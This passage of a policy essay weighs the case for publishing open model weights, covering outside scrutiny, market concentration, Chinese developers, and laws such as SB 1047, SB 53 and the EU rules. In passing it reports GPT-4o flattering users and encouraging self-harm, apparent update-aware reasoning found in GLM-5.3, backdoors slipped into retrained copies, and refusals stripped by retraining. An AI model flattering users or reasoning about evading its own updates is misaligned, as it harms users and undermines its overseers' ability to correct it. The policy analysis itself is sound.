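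The two totals are a poor guide to which program did more good, because the teams examined different software and may have counted differently. In both programs, the developer chose partners and got much of the work done before a more dangerous model became widely available. So the defensive value of a strong model does not depend entirely on open release.

Restricted access leaves out many defenders. Anthropic chose who took part in Glasswing, and defenders outside such a program get the ordinary service, with refusals like those Hugging Face met. A town hospital or a volunteer software project is unlikely to be a priority for selection. Selected teams can search widely used software, while open models are more valuable to defenders with unusual systems, private data or an emergency. The size of this benefit depends on how many such defenders have the skill and hardware to run a large model.

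### The comparison with open-source software

Much of the scrutiny argument's appeal comes from open-source software. Programmers say that with enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow. Someone reads the code, finds a faulty line and proposes a correction. The maintainers publish a new version, and users install it.

Nobody can find a dangerous ability by reading a model's weights, because it isn't stored in any single one of the model's billions of numbers. Outsiders have to test the model or study its internal activity. Having the weights gives them more ways to do this than using the model through a service would, but they can still miss a fault that appears only in response to unusual inputs.

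The training data and code that most developers withhold are closer to what programmers call source code. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* lists the data specific to that model among the things Z.ai had not disclosed. Irregular therefore could not search the training data when it studied whether GLM-5.3 had memorized the programs used in a test, and had to rely on the model's behavior.

Casper and colleagues conclude that a rigorous science of managing these risks needs open research, methods and evaluations as well as open weights. They give the example of studies which found that removing dangerous material from training data greatly reduced a model's knowledge of biological risks, whereas Wallace and colleagues found one version of this method ineffective for gpt-oss. Outsiders have trouble explaining the difference because developers often don't report how much data they removed or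 how much computing they used to remove it. In the talk, Casper says he looked through recent popular open models and found little consistent reporting on what their developers had done.

A developer that wants credit for outside scrutiny could promise to publish this information, and its framework would be a sensible place to do so. In version 2 of its framework, Meta commits to reporting how much time and effort it spent drawing out a model's abilities and what access it gave outside evaluators, but it does not promise to publish the training data.

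The comparison with software is weakest for repairs. A user of faulty software is usually the one at risk, and so wants the fix. The same is true of some faults in models. If researchers discover that an open model writes insecure code, most people who run it will want a better version. But if they discover that it can break into company networks, people who want to use it for that will keep the old copy.

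Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluators then found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to an earlier version. It could not have done this with the open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month. Outsiders found the fault in GPT-4o without having the weights, and OpenAI could withdraw the faulty version because users didn't have them either.

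People retrain open models, combine them with other software and pass them on, often across borders. A study of the original may therefore not apply to the version a company runs, and any contributor along the way could have inserted a backdoor. Free software has this problem too, but a programmer can compare two versions line by line and see what someone changed. Comparing two sets of weights shows which numbers differ, but not how those differences affect the model's behavior.

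### Whether wide access favors defenders

Dario Amodei replied to the signatories of the July 2026 letter in a statement that Anthropic published the same month. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good and denied that Anthropic had ever sought a ban on open weights. But he rejected the letter's assumptions that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and he considered the opposite at least as likely.

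Amodei's main example is biology. A sufficiently capable model might let people quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with widely available materials. Protecting a population would take years even in the best case, and Amodei's example of that case is Operation Warp Speed, the American Covid-19 vaccine program. In software, by contrast, engineers can sometimes write a patch within days, perhaps with help from the model that found the flaw, but attackers still benefit when users delay installing it.

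Amodei has not shown that any current open model has this biological ability, and the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that the materials and instructions would be enough. But Amodei's claim is about what would happen if a model did have the ability, which is the case that matters for a safety framework. If such a model were released and outsiders discovered the ability a month later, it would be too late to keep it from attackers, and there would be no patch to install.

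The broad community is also poorly placed to check for biological risks. Meta notes in version 2 that studying certain catastrophic risks will necessarily involve government officials, because they have the specialized knowledge. Researchers who found that a public model could help with a weapon would have good reason to keep the details private, so their colleagues could not easily verify the result.

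Amodei wants mandatory safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, with exemptions for less capable ones such as those from startups and universities. Anthropic may benefit from rules on open models, but its own models would have to pass the same tests. Open models could also do well, since Amodei thinks testing should establish whether they pose more risk and the answer should not be assumed beforehand. Someone who believes that openness favors defenders could accept that and expect the results to support their belief.

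### When scrutiny could replace a threshold

Unlike a threshold, which applies before release, outside scrutiny of published weights comes too late to prevent the release of the model being studied. It can still constrain a developer if findings about one model change what the developer does with the next.

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, 2026, about two months after GLM-5.2, and released the weights roughly two weeks later. CAISI published its assessment on September 17, followed by Anthropic on September 29 and Apollo on October 15. Pogorelec reported Irregular's tests on October 30. If Z.ai keeps releasing models about every two months, most of these findings would arrive just before it has to decide about a successor. They could affect that decision if Z.ai were willing to wait and read them.

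Studying one model's weights might not reveal its successor's main danger. Nobody could have measured GLM-5.3's large gain in building exploits by studying GLM-5.2's weights. Findings about safeguards probably carry over better. Researchers who can easily strip one model's protections have good reason to expect the same result with the next if its developer trains it the same way.

Some outside scrutiny could take place before the weights are published. Casper and colleagues recommend releasing models in stages, so that a developer can watch for unexpected uses and change its plans before publishing the weights. Moonshot AI and Z.ai both left a gap of this kind before publishing the weights of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. Outsiders can run many tests during such a gap, though the published assessments of GLM-5.3 appeared between five and eleven weeks after its announcement. To test whether a model's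 safeguards survive retraining, outsiders need the weights or at least a way to retrain the model, and the developer could give selected testers either one in private.

Outside findings might influence a decision through two provisions in Meta's version 2. Meta promises to update a preparedness report promptly when changed circumstances, such as a major incident, materially alter its assessment of a model's risk. It also considers evaluations of other relevant models, and incidents involving them, when it judges the risk of a new model. But Meta decides which findings are material, the first provision requires only a revised report, and neither provision obliges Meta to delay anything.

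A company could adopt a firmer rule. If outsiders restored a dangerous ability to one of its models by retraining it, the company would not publish the weights of a more capable model until that model withstood the same attack. This rule would use the community's work and answer the charge, because it could forbid a release that the company wanted. It would also be a binding threshold, since the company would have to commit in advance to a response to the evidence that outside scrutiny supplied.

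There is little sign so far that scrutiny has this effect without such a rule. Outside findings led OpenAI to reverse its GPT-4o update, but that was a closed model. Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3 after outsiders had voiced alarm about GLM-5.2, though the reason it gave was the new model's own hacking ability. There seems to be no public record of an open-weight developer withholding or postponing a model because outsiders had found a fault in its predecessor. Apollo's discovery gives Z.ai a chance to provide one by checking for update-aware reasoning while it trains its next model and publishing the result before it releases the weights.

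## Evidence on whether open weights spread power

Some defenders of open weights care less about faults in the models than about who controls them. They argue that it is dangerous for a few companies to control advanced AI, and that a model anyone can download makes other companies, universities and governments less dependent on those few. They conclude that a developer deciding whether to publish weights should accept some risk of misuse for the sake of this independence.

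### The case for spreading control

In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), Elizabeth Seger and colleagues set out the argument that open weights spread power, though they doubt that it justifies publishing the most capable models. The argument is partly economic, since AI may create enormous wealth and open models let more businesses earn a share of it. It is also political, since AI companies' products may reshape much of public life, but the companies are unelected and serve mainly their shareholders.

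Seger and colleagues distinguish four things people mean by "democratizing" AI. Open weights do most to let more people develop AI, since anyone may modify a published model. They also help more people use AI, and they spread profits somewhat, because a business can earn money from a model without paying its developer. They do least to give more people a role in governing AI, since someone who downloads a model still has no say in what the developer builds next.

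Hrant Kostanyan, who works at the open-model company Reflection, argues for national and institutional independence in the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026). Kostanyan compares using a closed model to renting and using an open one to owning. A closed provider can raise its prices or change its terms, and if it has an outage or receives a government order, every business that depends on it is affected. For example, *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the US government briefly suspended foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 on national security grounds. A foreign company running a downloaded model on its own machines would have kept access.

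Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives examples of such ownership. A broadcaster in New Zealand builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market, under a license that keeps the recordings with the communities that supplied them. In Switzerland, a public consortium trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and training code. Both projects are gains in independence, but a strict framework would probably have allowed them too, because a speech model is far below any company's danger threshold and nothing suggests that the Swiss model is close to one.

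Defenders have to show that independence is worth some additional danger. In a statement quoted by CSET, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said the short-term dangers of proprietary systems that "mediate everyone's digital diet" were considerably greater than those of any imagined catastrophe from misused open models. Someone who agrees should accept a high threshold for withholding weights. But LeCun said this when models were much weaker, and the statement includes no estimate of either danger.

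### How concentrated the market is

Kostanyan cites an estimate that three providers account for about 88% of US companies' use of language models through APIs, which let other software call a model. The figure comes from *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* by Tully, Redfern and colleagues (2025), who surveyed 495 decision-makers for the investment firm Menlo Ventures. They estimated that Anthropic received about 40% of spending, OpenAI about 27% and Google about 21%.

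Menlo Ventures invests in Anthropic. The investment firm a16z, which has a stake in OpenAI, ran its own survey, described in The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI but Anthropic is gaining fast*. It put OpenAI's share of spending at about 56%, and the executives surveyed expected the same three companies to have a combined 89% in 2026. Each survey ranked first the company its sponsor had invested in, so the ranking is doubtful, but the two surveys' totals for the three companies are close.

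The total has since risen to 95%. Menlo Ventures' *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* (2026) gives Anthropic 55%, OpenAI 31% and Google 9%. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a common measure of concentration, adds the squares of companies' percentage shares, so a monopoly scores 10,000. These three companies alone contribute 40² + 27² + 21² = 2,770 in 2025 and 55² + 31² + 9² = 4,067 in 2026. The US government's 2023 merger guidelines call a market highly concentrated above 1,800.

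The premise that a few companies dominate is therefore sound, at least for American business spending, but each company's position is less secure than their combined share suggests. Tully and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had half the market in 2023 and Anthropic 12%. Customers have changed suppliers quickly, but mostly within the same small group.

Open models do much better on platforms that let developers switch between models easily. OpenRouter's *State of AI, 2026* (2026) covers a year of traffic on one such platform, and Kitson's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (2026) covers another, run by Vercel. Both count tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write. 岳's *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* (2026) reports the change among US companies from the Menlo Ventures survey.

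| Where | When | Open models' share of tokens | Open models' share of spending | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US companies | September 2025 | 11% | 6% | 岳 |
| US companies | September 2026 | 19% | 4% | 岳 |
| Vercel | August 2026 | 56% | Not given | Kitson |
| OpenRouter | Week of December 1, 2025 | 31% | Not given | OpenRouter |
| OpenRouter | Week of November 23, 2026 | 78% | Just over a quarter | OpenRouter |

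Price explains why US companies' use of open models rose while the models' share of spending fell. According to 岳, a million tokens cost an average of $0.13 from an open model and $0.70 from a closed one. At those prices, open models' 19% share of tokens should account for about 4% of spending [(0.19 × 0.13) ÷ (0.19 × 0.13 + 0.81 × 0.70)], which is what the survey found. A defender can fairly object that spending understates the importance of open models.

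Token counts have the opposite fault. AI agents send the same instructions and files back to a model at every step, and OpenRouter found that the average agent request in October carried 86,200 tokens, compared with about 3,500 for a person's. Developers have good reason to give that bulk work to the cheapest model. Counts from these platforms also miss the most independent users, the companies that run downloaded copies on their own machines. So nobody has a good measure of how many organizations could manage without the closed providers. Kulp (2026), in *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches*, found that in August open models were still far from the norm in large companies, outside niches such as highly regulated industries.

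### Reliance on Chinese developers

At the end of 2025, Chinese models made up only about a tenth of American companies' use of open models, according to Tully and colleagues. By September 2026 they received 89% of spending on open models. 岳 puts the shares at 61% for Moonshot AI's Kimi, 15% for DeepSeek, 11% for Z.ai's GLM and 3% for Alibaba's Qwen, while Meta's Llama received 7%. The change is far too large to be explained by one survey measuring use and the other spending.

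Chinese laboratories also build the strongest open models. Nolan reports that Hugging Face found the largest and most capable open model was Chinese in almost every month of 2026. Meta's release of Muse Spark Open in October gave American users a stronger domestic option, but it came after the September survey.

By the same index, spending on open models is about as concentrated as spending on closed ones (61² + 15² + 11² + 7² + 3² = 4,125). However, this figure overstates Moonshot AI's power, because competing hosts can offer Kimi and Moonshot AI cannot take back a copy that a customer has downloaded. An American company that uses both Claude and Kimi also depends less on any one company or government than one that uses only Claude.

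Users of Chinese open models still depend on China for future models. Özcan and colleagues say the Chinese government may restrict open releases to protect its strategic interests, as the tiered policy now emerging in Beijing would do. Kostanyan adds concerns about censorship and concludes that countries should develop their own open models. Hedlin (2026) similarly argues in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that the US government should commit tens of billions of dollars to buying open models that meet performance and safety standards. If they are right, the benefit of a new open model depends partly on where it comes from, and an American or European model no better than Kimi K3 could still make its users less dependent on China.

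### What the weights leave behind

David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West argue that open AI can leave power concentrated. Someone who downloads a model gets the product of an expensive process but not the means to repeat it. Seger and colleagues, who quote an early version of the argument, add that openness can strengthen the original developer. Outsiders improve the model without pay, the developer adopts their best ideas, and it can easily hire programmers who already know its tools.

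Computing power is the clearest example of what weights don't supply. Hedlin cites an estimate that the United States hosts 75% of the world's computing capacity. A model the size of Kimi K3 needs powerful hardware to run, so many customers rent access from a host. Nolan describes talks in which Moonshot AI sought up to 30% of what Microsoft, Amazon and Google would earn from Kimi K3 services. If such deals go ahead, much of the money spent on an open Chinese model will go to large American cloud companies.

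Developers usually don't release their training data either. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the full account of its data that the usual definition of open source requires. Skill is also scarce. In the Menlo Ventures survey reported in 观察者网's *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (2026), only 10% of AI developers trained existing models further, and 91% of those relied on outside partners.

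Users of open models depend on developers to keep publishing new ones. Open models' share of American business use fell from 19% in 2024 to 11% in 2025, which Tully and colleagues attributed partly to the lack of a major new Llama release after April 2025. Publishing is also hard to finance. Hedlin notes that some open-weight companies struggle to raise money because investors see less profit in a product that is given away, and Nolan reports that DeepSeek lost 715 million yuan on revenue of 475 million yuan in the first seven months of 2026.

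Models also become outdated quickly. Mozilla cites an average gap of about four months between open and closed models. If open releases stopped tomorrow and closed models kept improving at the same pace, people using the last open model would be about sixteen months behind a year later.

The best reply to Widder, Whittaker and West is that customers need only a credible alternative, not the ability to build a rival model, to gain a good deal of independence. 凤凰网's *狂降95%成本！美国大厂疯狂“白嫖”中国AI，背后真相却让人心酸* (2026) describes Lindy, a 25-person company whose monthly AI bill had exceeded its payroll. Lindy switched from Claude to DeepSeek-V4 and said its costs fell by about 95%. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase made GLM-5.2 and Kimi K2.7 its engineers' default models and cut its AI spending by almost half. An executive interviewed by Kulp had a strategic reason for considering the same move, since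 a closed laboratory might launch a product that competed with the executive's company.

This reply works for customers like these, who pay less, can leave a supplier they distrust, and can keep a working model whatever the supplier does. But on this view, a few companies will still decide what the most advanced models are like. The three leading companies' share of spending also rose from 88% to 95% while open models were improving rapidly. Without open models, that share might have risen further, or closed models might have cost more, but there is no way to tell from the market figures.

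### Companies and governments, or anyone at all

Publishing a model's weights gives the same files to a hospital, a small country and a criminal. Spreading power among companies and governments can limit the dominance of a few, but that doesn't automatically justify spreading the ability to cause a catastrophe among individuals, which danger thresholds are meant to prevent.

The danger of sharing a model depends on how many people can use it. Suppose one person in a million would use a certain model to attempt mass murder. If 200 institutions each gave 1,000 people access, there would be about an 18% chance that at least one of them was such a person. If 100 million people could use the model, there would be about 100 such people. Institutions also screen their staff and can record what they do. Sharing the model only with institutions would give them most of the independence that Kostanyan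 describes, with far less danger.

Seger and colleagues make a similar point about a drug-discovery system that could also discover poisons. A few qualified people could operate it while everyone who needed the resulting medicines received them. They also describe "gated download", in which a developer gives vetted recipients the weights to run on their own hardware. Unlike customers of a closed service, these recipients would keep a working model if the developer later changed its terms.

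Gated download has two serious weaknesses. One leak makes the model public, and somebody has to choose the recipients. If the developer chooses, it remains a gatekeeper, as Anthropic is in Project Glasswing, and may favor organizations useful to its business. Hanna Foerster, a computer scientist interviewed by Hall in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, says some closed providers give special access to researchers who study defense, but academics who study attacks find it much harder to get. Seger and colleagues suggest that a body representing several interests could decide which researchers get access. This would help if the body were independent and quick.

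Most commercial users don't need the dangerous abilities. Nolan reports that Thomson Reuters replaced Claude for some document review with a model adapted from Qwen, and that Fable 5 accounted for only 6% of the tokens businesses bought from Anthropic. A threshold that stopped only the most dangerous open models would still leave companies like Thomson Reuters with many models they could use. Programming is the exception, because improving a model's ability to write and repair code is likely to improve its ability to attack software too. Withholding the open models most capable of attacking software may therefore also deprive users of the best open models for programming.

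The power a government wants may be the dangerous ability itself. A country without a leading AI company might want a strong hacking model to defend its networks, or to avoid relying on American permission to defend them. That is a good reason to share such a model with that country's government, but a weaker reason to publish the weights, because publishing them would also give the model to the country's enemies and every criminal group able to run it.

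### What the benefit can justify

Independence is a legitimate reason to accept some risk, so it can justify a higher threshold than safety alone would. But Meta promises to consider benefits as well as risks and gives no method for weighing them, and a company that wants people to adopt its model has an interest in rating the benefits of adoption highly. Özcan and colleagues list commercial motives for publishing weights, such as lowering the price of a rival's product or increasing demand for the developer's other products. A framework could limit this bias by requiring the company to state who would gain independence, from whom, and why restricted access would not be enough.

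If a developer counts only the danger that its own model adds, it can't fairly count the independence that all open models provide. A developer may argue that its model adds little danger because a similar open model already exists, but then its model probably adds little independence for the same reason. The main exception is a model from a different country or company, which protects users if the existing supplier stops publishing.

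A careful weighing of this kind might show that the company is right to publish all its models. But if independence justifies a threshold so high that the company never expects to reach it, the threshold still doesn't restrict what it publishes.

Concern about concentrated power can also count against a light framework. Seger and colleagues point out that deciding to publish a highly capable model is an exercise of power, and that people outside the company should probably share in the decision. Publication exposes even people who never use the model to its risks, but a light framework leaves the choice to a few executives at one company.

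## Evidence on whether heavier requirements protect closed companies

Strict rules can also concentrate power if established companies can meet them more easily than their rivals can. Some defenders of light frameworks fear this, and argue that heavier requirements would leave advanced AI to the few companies that keep their models closed.

A requirement could favor closed companies in three ways. It might impose a fixed cost, such as safety tests that cost a startup about as much as they cost Google. It might impose duties that no open-weight developer can carry out, such as monitoring how people use a model or cutting off their access. Or it might make developers liable for what other people do with modified copies of their models, misuse that a closed company can largely prevent but an open-weight developer usually can't even see.

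Exempting small companies from the requirements is a good way to address the fixed costs of compliance. It doesn't help a large open-weight developer such as Meta, which can't recall model weights once people have downloaded them, even though it can afford any test.

### What compliance costs

The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated the fixed costs of the European Parliament's draft rules for general-purpose models, the strictest version then under negotiation. The Future Society assumed each model would need five extra staff, paid San Francisco salaries, for at least three months of internal tests, plus an outside evaluation and paperwork. The columns below show the smallest and largest models it considered.

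| | Smaller model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|
| Total investment | €61 million | €1,993 million |
| Internal tests | €0.36 million | €0.64 million |
| Outside evaluation | €0.10 million | €0.41 million |
| Documentation and quality management | €0.36 million | €0.36 million |
| Total compliance cost | €0.82 million | €1.41 million |
| Share of investment | 1.34% | 0.07% |

Relative to investment, the burden on the smaller developer is about nineteen times as heavy, but an extra 1.34% would seldom decide whether a company builds a model. The fixed-cost argument is therefore correct that small developers bear a heavier burden, but on these figures that burden is small.

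The figures are three years old, and The Future Society, which produced them, wanted stricter rules. Its estimates also left out tests that companies were already running. For open weights, the most expensive omission may be retraining a model as an attacker would, which OpenAI did before releasing gpt-oss. That takes computing power as well as specialists, but the estimate for internal tests covers only salaries.

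Delay could cost more than the tests. The Future Society put staff costs at about €41 million a year for either model. If a developer had to wait three months for approval and its staff had nothing else to do, the wait would cost about €10 million, or 17% of the investment in the smaller model and 0.5% of that in the larger one. In practice, staff would start on the next model, so the loss in wages would be smaller, but the finished model would also lose value as rivals overtook it. The entrenchment argument is therefore stronger against making developers wait for approval than against requiring them to run tests.

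### The fight over SB 1047

*Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which the California Legislature passed in August 2024, raised all three concerns. It covered models whose training cost more than $100 million and used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Their developers would have had to write a safety protocol, hire an outside auditor every year from 2026, and withhold any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Critical harms included mass casualties from a weapon of mass destruction and at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

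The $100 million floor largely addressed the complaint about fixed costs. If compliance cost about as much as The Future Society estimated, it would have added roughly 1% to the cost of the cheapest model covered.

The bill also required developers to be able to shut a model down, but its definition of a full shutdown included only copies that the developer controlled. Meta would therefore not have had to switch off a copy of an open-weight model on someone else's computer.

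The bill's treatment of modified models gave open-weight developers a better reason to object. It required them to take reasonable care that modified copies would not cause or materially enable critical harm. Someone who retrained a covered model became its new developer only if they spent more than $10 million and used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations. The original developer therefore kept some responsibility for every modification below either threshold, including the removal of safeguards.

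That responsibility didn't cover harm if the model had only supplied information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the fine for a first offense could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, or $10 million for a model that used $100 million of computing. Courts could also have added damages. A developer that had tested for retraining and acted on the results would have had a defense, but one that had relied on easily removed refusals would have been in a weaker position.

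OpenAI, a closed company, opposed the bill, according to Gluck (2024) in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*. This is some evidence against the theory that closed companies want strict rules to hold back open rivals, though OpenAI may have judged that its own costs would exceed any advantage.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. His *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024) did not mention open weights. His main objection was that a size-based threshold could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous as expensive ones. If Newsom was right, the exemption that protects small developers from fixed costs also leaves some dangerous models outside the law.

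### Size and openness in the laws that followed

California's next attempt, Senate Bill 53, was much lighter. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage, according to the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025). Its heaviest duties, including publishing a framework, apply to developers of very large models with annual revenue above $500 million, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Developers of such models with lower revenue must still publish a report on each one, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).

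An earlier draft had set the revenue threshold at $100 million. A California State Assembly committee said the threshold was meant to avoid overburdening startups. The same draft would have required developers only to disclose whether they could shut a model down, not to have that ability.

New York moved in the same direction. Its RAISE Act originally used computing power to determine which large developers had the main duties. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that lawmakers replaced that test with California's $500 million revenue threshold and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

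The European Union's rules have no comparable revenue threshold. They presume that a model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, and its developer must notify the European Commission. *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* explains that the developer may then submit evidence that its model does not pose systemic risks. The EU exempts open-source models from some documentation duties unless they pose systemic risk.

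| Rule | Who carries the main duties | Treatment of open weights | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Developers of models that cost over $100 million to train | Shutdown only of copies the developer controls; some responsibility for modified copies | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| SB 53 | Developers of very large models with revenue over $500 million | No separate standard | In force |
| RAISE Act | As in SB 53 | No separate standard | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
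| EU rules | Developers of models presumed or found to pose systemic risk | Exemption from some paperwork, lost if the model poses systemic risk | Duties apply since August 2, 2025 |

The dates for New York and the EU come from *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* and Steptoe's *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable*. The state laws may not last, because in December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

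The American laws offer little evidence about whether heavy rules stop open releases. SB 1047 never took effect, and the RAISE Act hasn't yet. SB 53 holds each company to the framework it has written, so it can stop a release only if that framework forbids it.

The EU's rules are a better test, because developers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce that risk. The fixed-cost argument is also strongest there. As training gets cheaper, more small developers will pass the threshold of 10²⁵ training operations. Because the rules have no revenue cutoff, the EU could exempt these developers only by raising the threshold or accepting their evidence that their models don't pose systemic risk. But even a canceled release would be hard to interpret, since a company might blame regulation for dropping a model that was disappointing.

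### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when companies shape rules to serve their own interests. In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He also blamed Anthropic for state rules that he said were damaging startups.

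By the following March, Sacks described the danger more precisely as a "permissioning regime", in which companies would need Washington's approval to release models or sell AI chips. MRC Free Speech America's *David Sacks Calls Out Anthropic’s Regulatory Plot* (2026) reports that Sacks thought Anthropic's motive might be ideological rather than commercial. That is a significant concession, but a rule can protect closed companies even if its supporters sincerely want safety.

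When Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, Sacks argued that other countries wouldn't follow America's rules and that bureaucratic controls would help China. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) added that American regulators cannot directly control a Chinese company's open release. This is a good objection to an American law that aims to keep dangerous weights off the internet. It also weakens the worry that heavier requirements would entrench closed American companies, because American rules can't fully protect them from open competition if Chinese developers keep publishing strong models.

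Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replies that the company designs its proposals to slow the leading companies and give smaller ones an advantage. He points to exemptions for companies with low revenue or low training costs (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*). He also wrote, in the July statement denying that he sought a ban on open weights, that barring American businesses from using Chinese open models would protect American AI companies from competition without stopping criminals.

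The details of Anthropic's proposal give this reply some support. In its June 2026 *Advanced AI Framework*, Anthropic (2026) proposed federal duties for developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These developers would have to publish and follow a safety framework, test for catastrophic risks, and give independent evaluators access to their best models. If an evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe, a government agency could seek fines, block further models until the developer fixed the problem, or in extreme cases restrict a model already in use.

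DeepSeek would probably be exempt. Nolan's figures for the first seven months of 2026 imply revenue of roughly $70 million and total spending of roughly $170 million. Even over a full year, both would be far below the financial limits. A proposal that exempts one of the world's best-known open-weight developers is poorly suited to eliminating open competition. It may also fail to contain dangerous models, which was Newsom's objection to size thresholds. Anthropic acknowledges that a threshold based on capability may eventually make sense.

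Amodei's July statement already leans toward basing requirements on capability, since the mandatory tests he wants would exempt less capable models rather than small companies. A small company with a very capable model might have to run the tests under this wording, though the June limits would exempt it. Basing a rule more on capability makes it cover the danger better but protects small developers less from fixed costs.

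Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026) also objects that a well-funded laboratory can manage testing more easily than a small open-source team. The law firm thinks exemptions below a capability threshold are the right structure, but doesn't think AI companies should set the threshold alone. Government funding for tests would be another remedy, and Anthropic's proposal includes government or pooled funding for evaluators.

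Anthropic's exemptions don't remove the disadvantage for large open-weight developers. Under the June proposal, evaluators would judge the risk of a model as deployed, "even taking active safeguards into account". A closed model could pass because its developer blocks dangerous requests and bans abusive accounts, while an equally capable open model failed. An order to restrict a model already in use would also have no effect on downloaded copies. Tech Policy Press' *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues that companies should reduce risks to acceptable levels whether or not they publish the weights. That standard would apply equally to both kinds of model, but it is harder to meet with open weights.

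An unequal result doesn't prove regulatory capture, however. If a closed company's safeguards stop attackers, its model is less dangerous in use, and a rule that ignored this would favor open developers. The result would be unfair if evaluators credited closed companies for safeguards that attackers can easily get around.

Evidence about the companies' motives is mixed. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) repeats a claim that leading AI laboratories or their allies lobby the Trump administration every three to five months to ban open weights. The claim came from one anonymous source, whom Axios described as close to the administration. The source did not name the laboratories, so the claim and Anthropic's denial may both be true.

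Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reported that both companies were warning policymakers about powerful open models, and that closed laboratories stand to benefit from greater scrutiny of those models. But the two companies supported different versions of a Massachusetts safety bill. Anthropic's version, unlike OpenAI's, required independent tests every six months and let the state's attorney general sue companies that failed to comply. If strict rules reliably defeated open competitors, OpenAI would have had a reason to support the stricter version.

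### Whether a strict threshold is a ban

Read literally, version 2 of Meta's framework already bars Meta from publishing the weights of a high-risk model until its safeguards can survive retraining. A law with the same condition would, for now, ban every open model above its threshold and would not affect those below it.

Such a ban would cover more open models as they improve. Open models trail closed ones by months in hacking, so they would soon reach almost any fixed threshold that closed models have already passed. After that, only closed models could keep improving. Techdirt's *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026) makes roughly this complaint, accusing Anthropic in the rest of its title of wanting to "ban everything that makes them good". The accusation is exaggerated, since many businesses are content with models well below the frontier, but a fixed threshold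 would limit what open models could do.

Techdirt also expects restrictions to backfire. It compares open models to Linux, the free operating system that runs much of the internet, and argues that if Americans can't publish competitive models, developers will build on Chinese ones. This is a serious drawback of a purely American rule. It would be less serious if the threshold were high enough to exempt most useful models, or if China adopted a similar limit for its most dangerous ones. Amodei concedes that testing would have to be global to be effective, and thinks China might cooperate at least on biological weapons because it would be in danger too.

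Governments can restrict closed models too. The brief American suspension of foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 also covered its Mythos 5, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The suspension hurt a closed company, but it also illustrates why closed companies can tolerate strict rules more easily. A government that wrongly allows a closed model can restrict it later, so it has less reason to demand strong evidence before release.

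A threshold can also delay a release without permanently blocking it. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company led by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, has proposed moving a model in stages from a monitored service to a full open release. According to SmarterX, the company would widen access only when the evidence supports it. A model that fails the test in January might pass in September if software companies have fixed the flaws it could exploit. The wait could be much longer for a model that fails because of biological risks.

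### Safeguards that survive release

Better safeguards could turn the ban into a condition that open-weight developers can meet. Most current safeguards train a model to refuse dangerous requests but leave the underlying knowledge in place, so a little retraining can undo them. Researchers are trying to publish models that lack the dangerous knowledge.

One method is to filter the training data. A developer might remove papers on making viruses more dangerous, so that an attacker would have to find the material and teach it to the model, which takes more work than undoing a refusal. But experiments have given conflicting results, and OpenAI found that one version of the method failed for gpt-oss. An attacker can also put the missing documents in a prompt or let the model search for them. Filtering suits biology better than hacking, because repairing software takes much of the same knowledge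 as attacking it.

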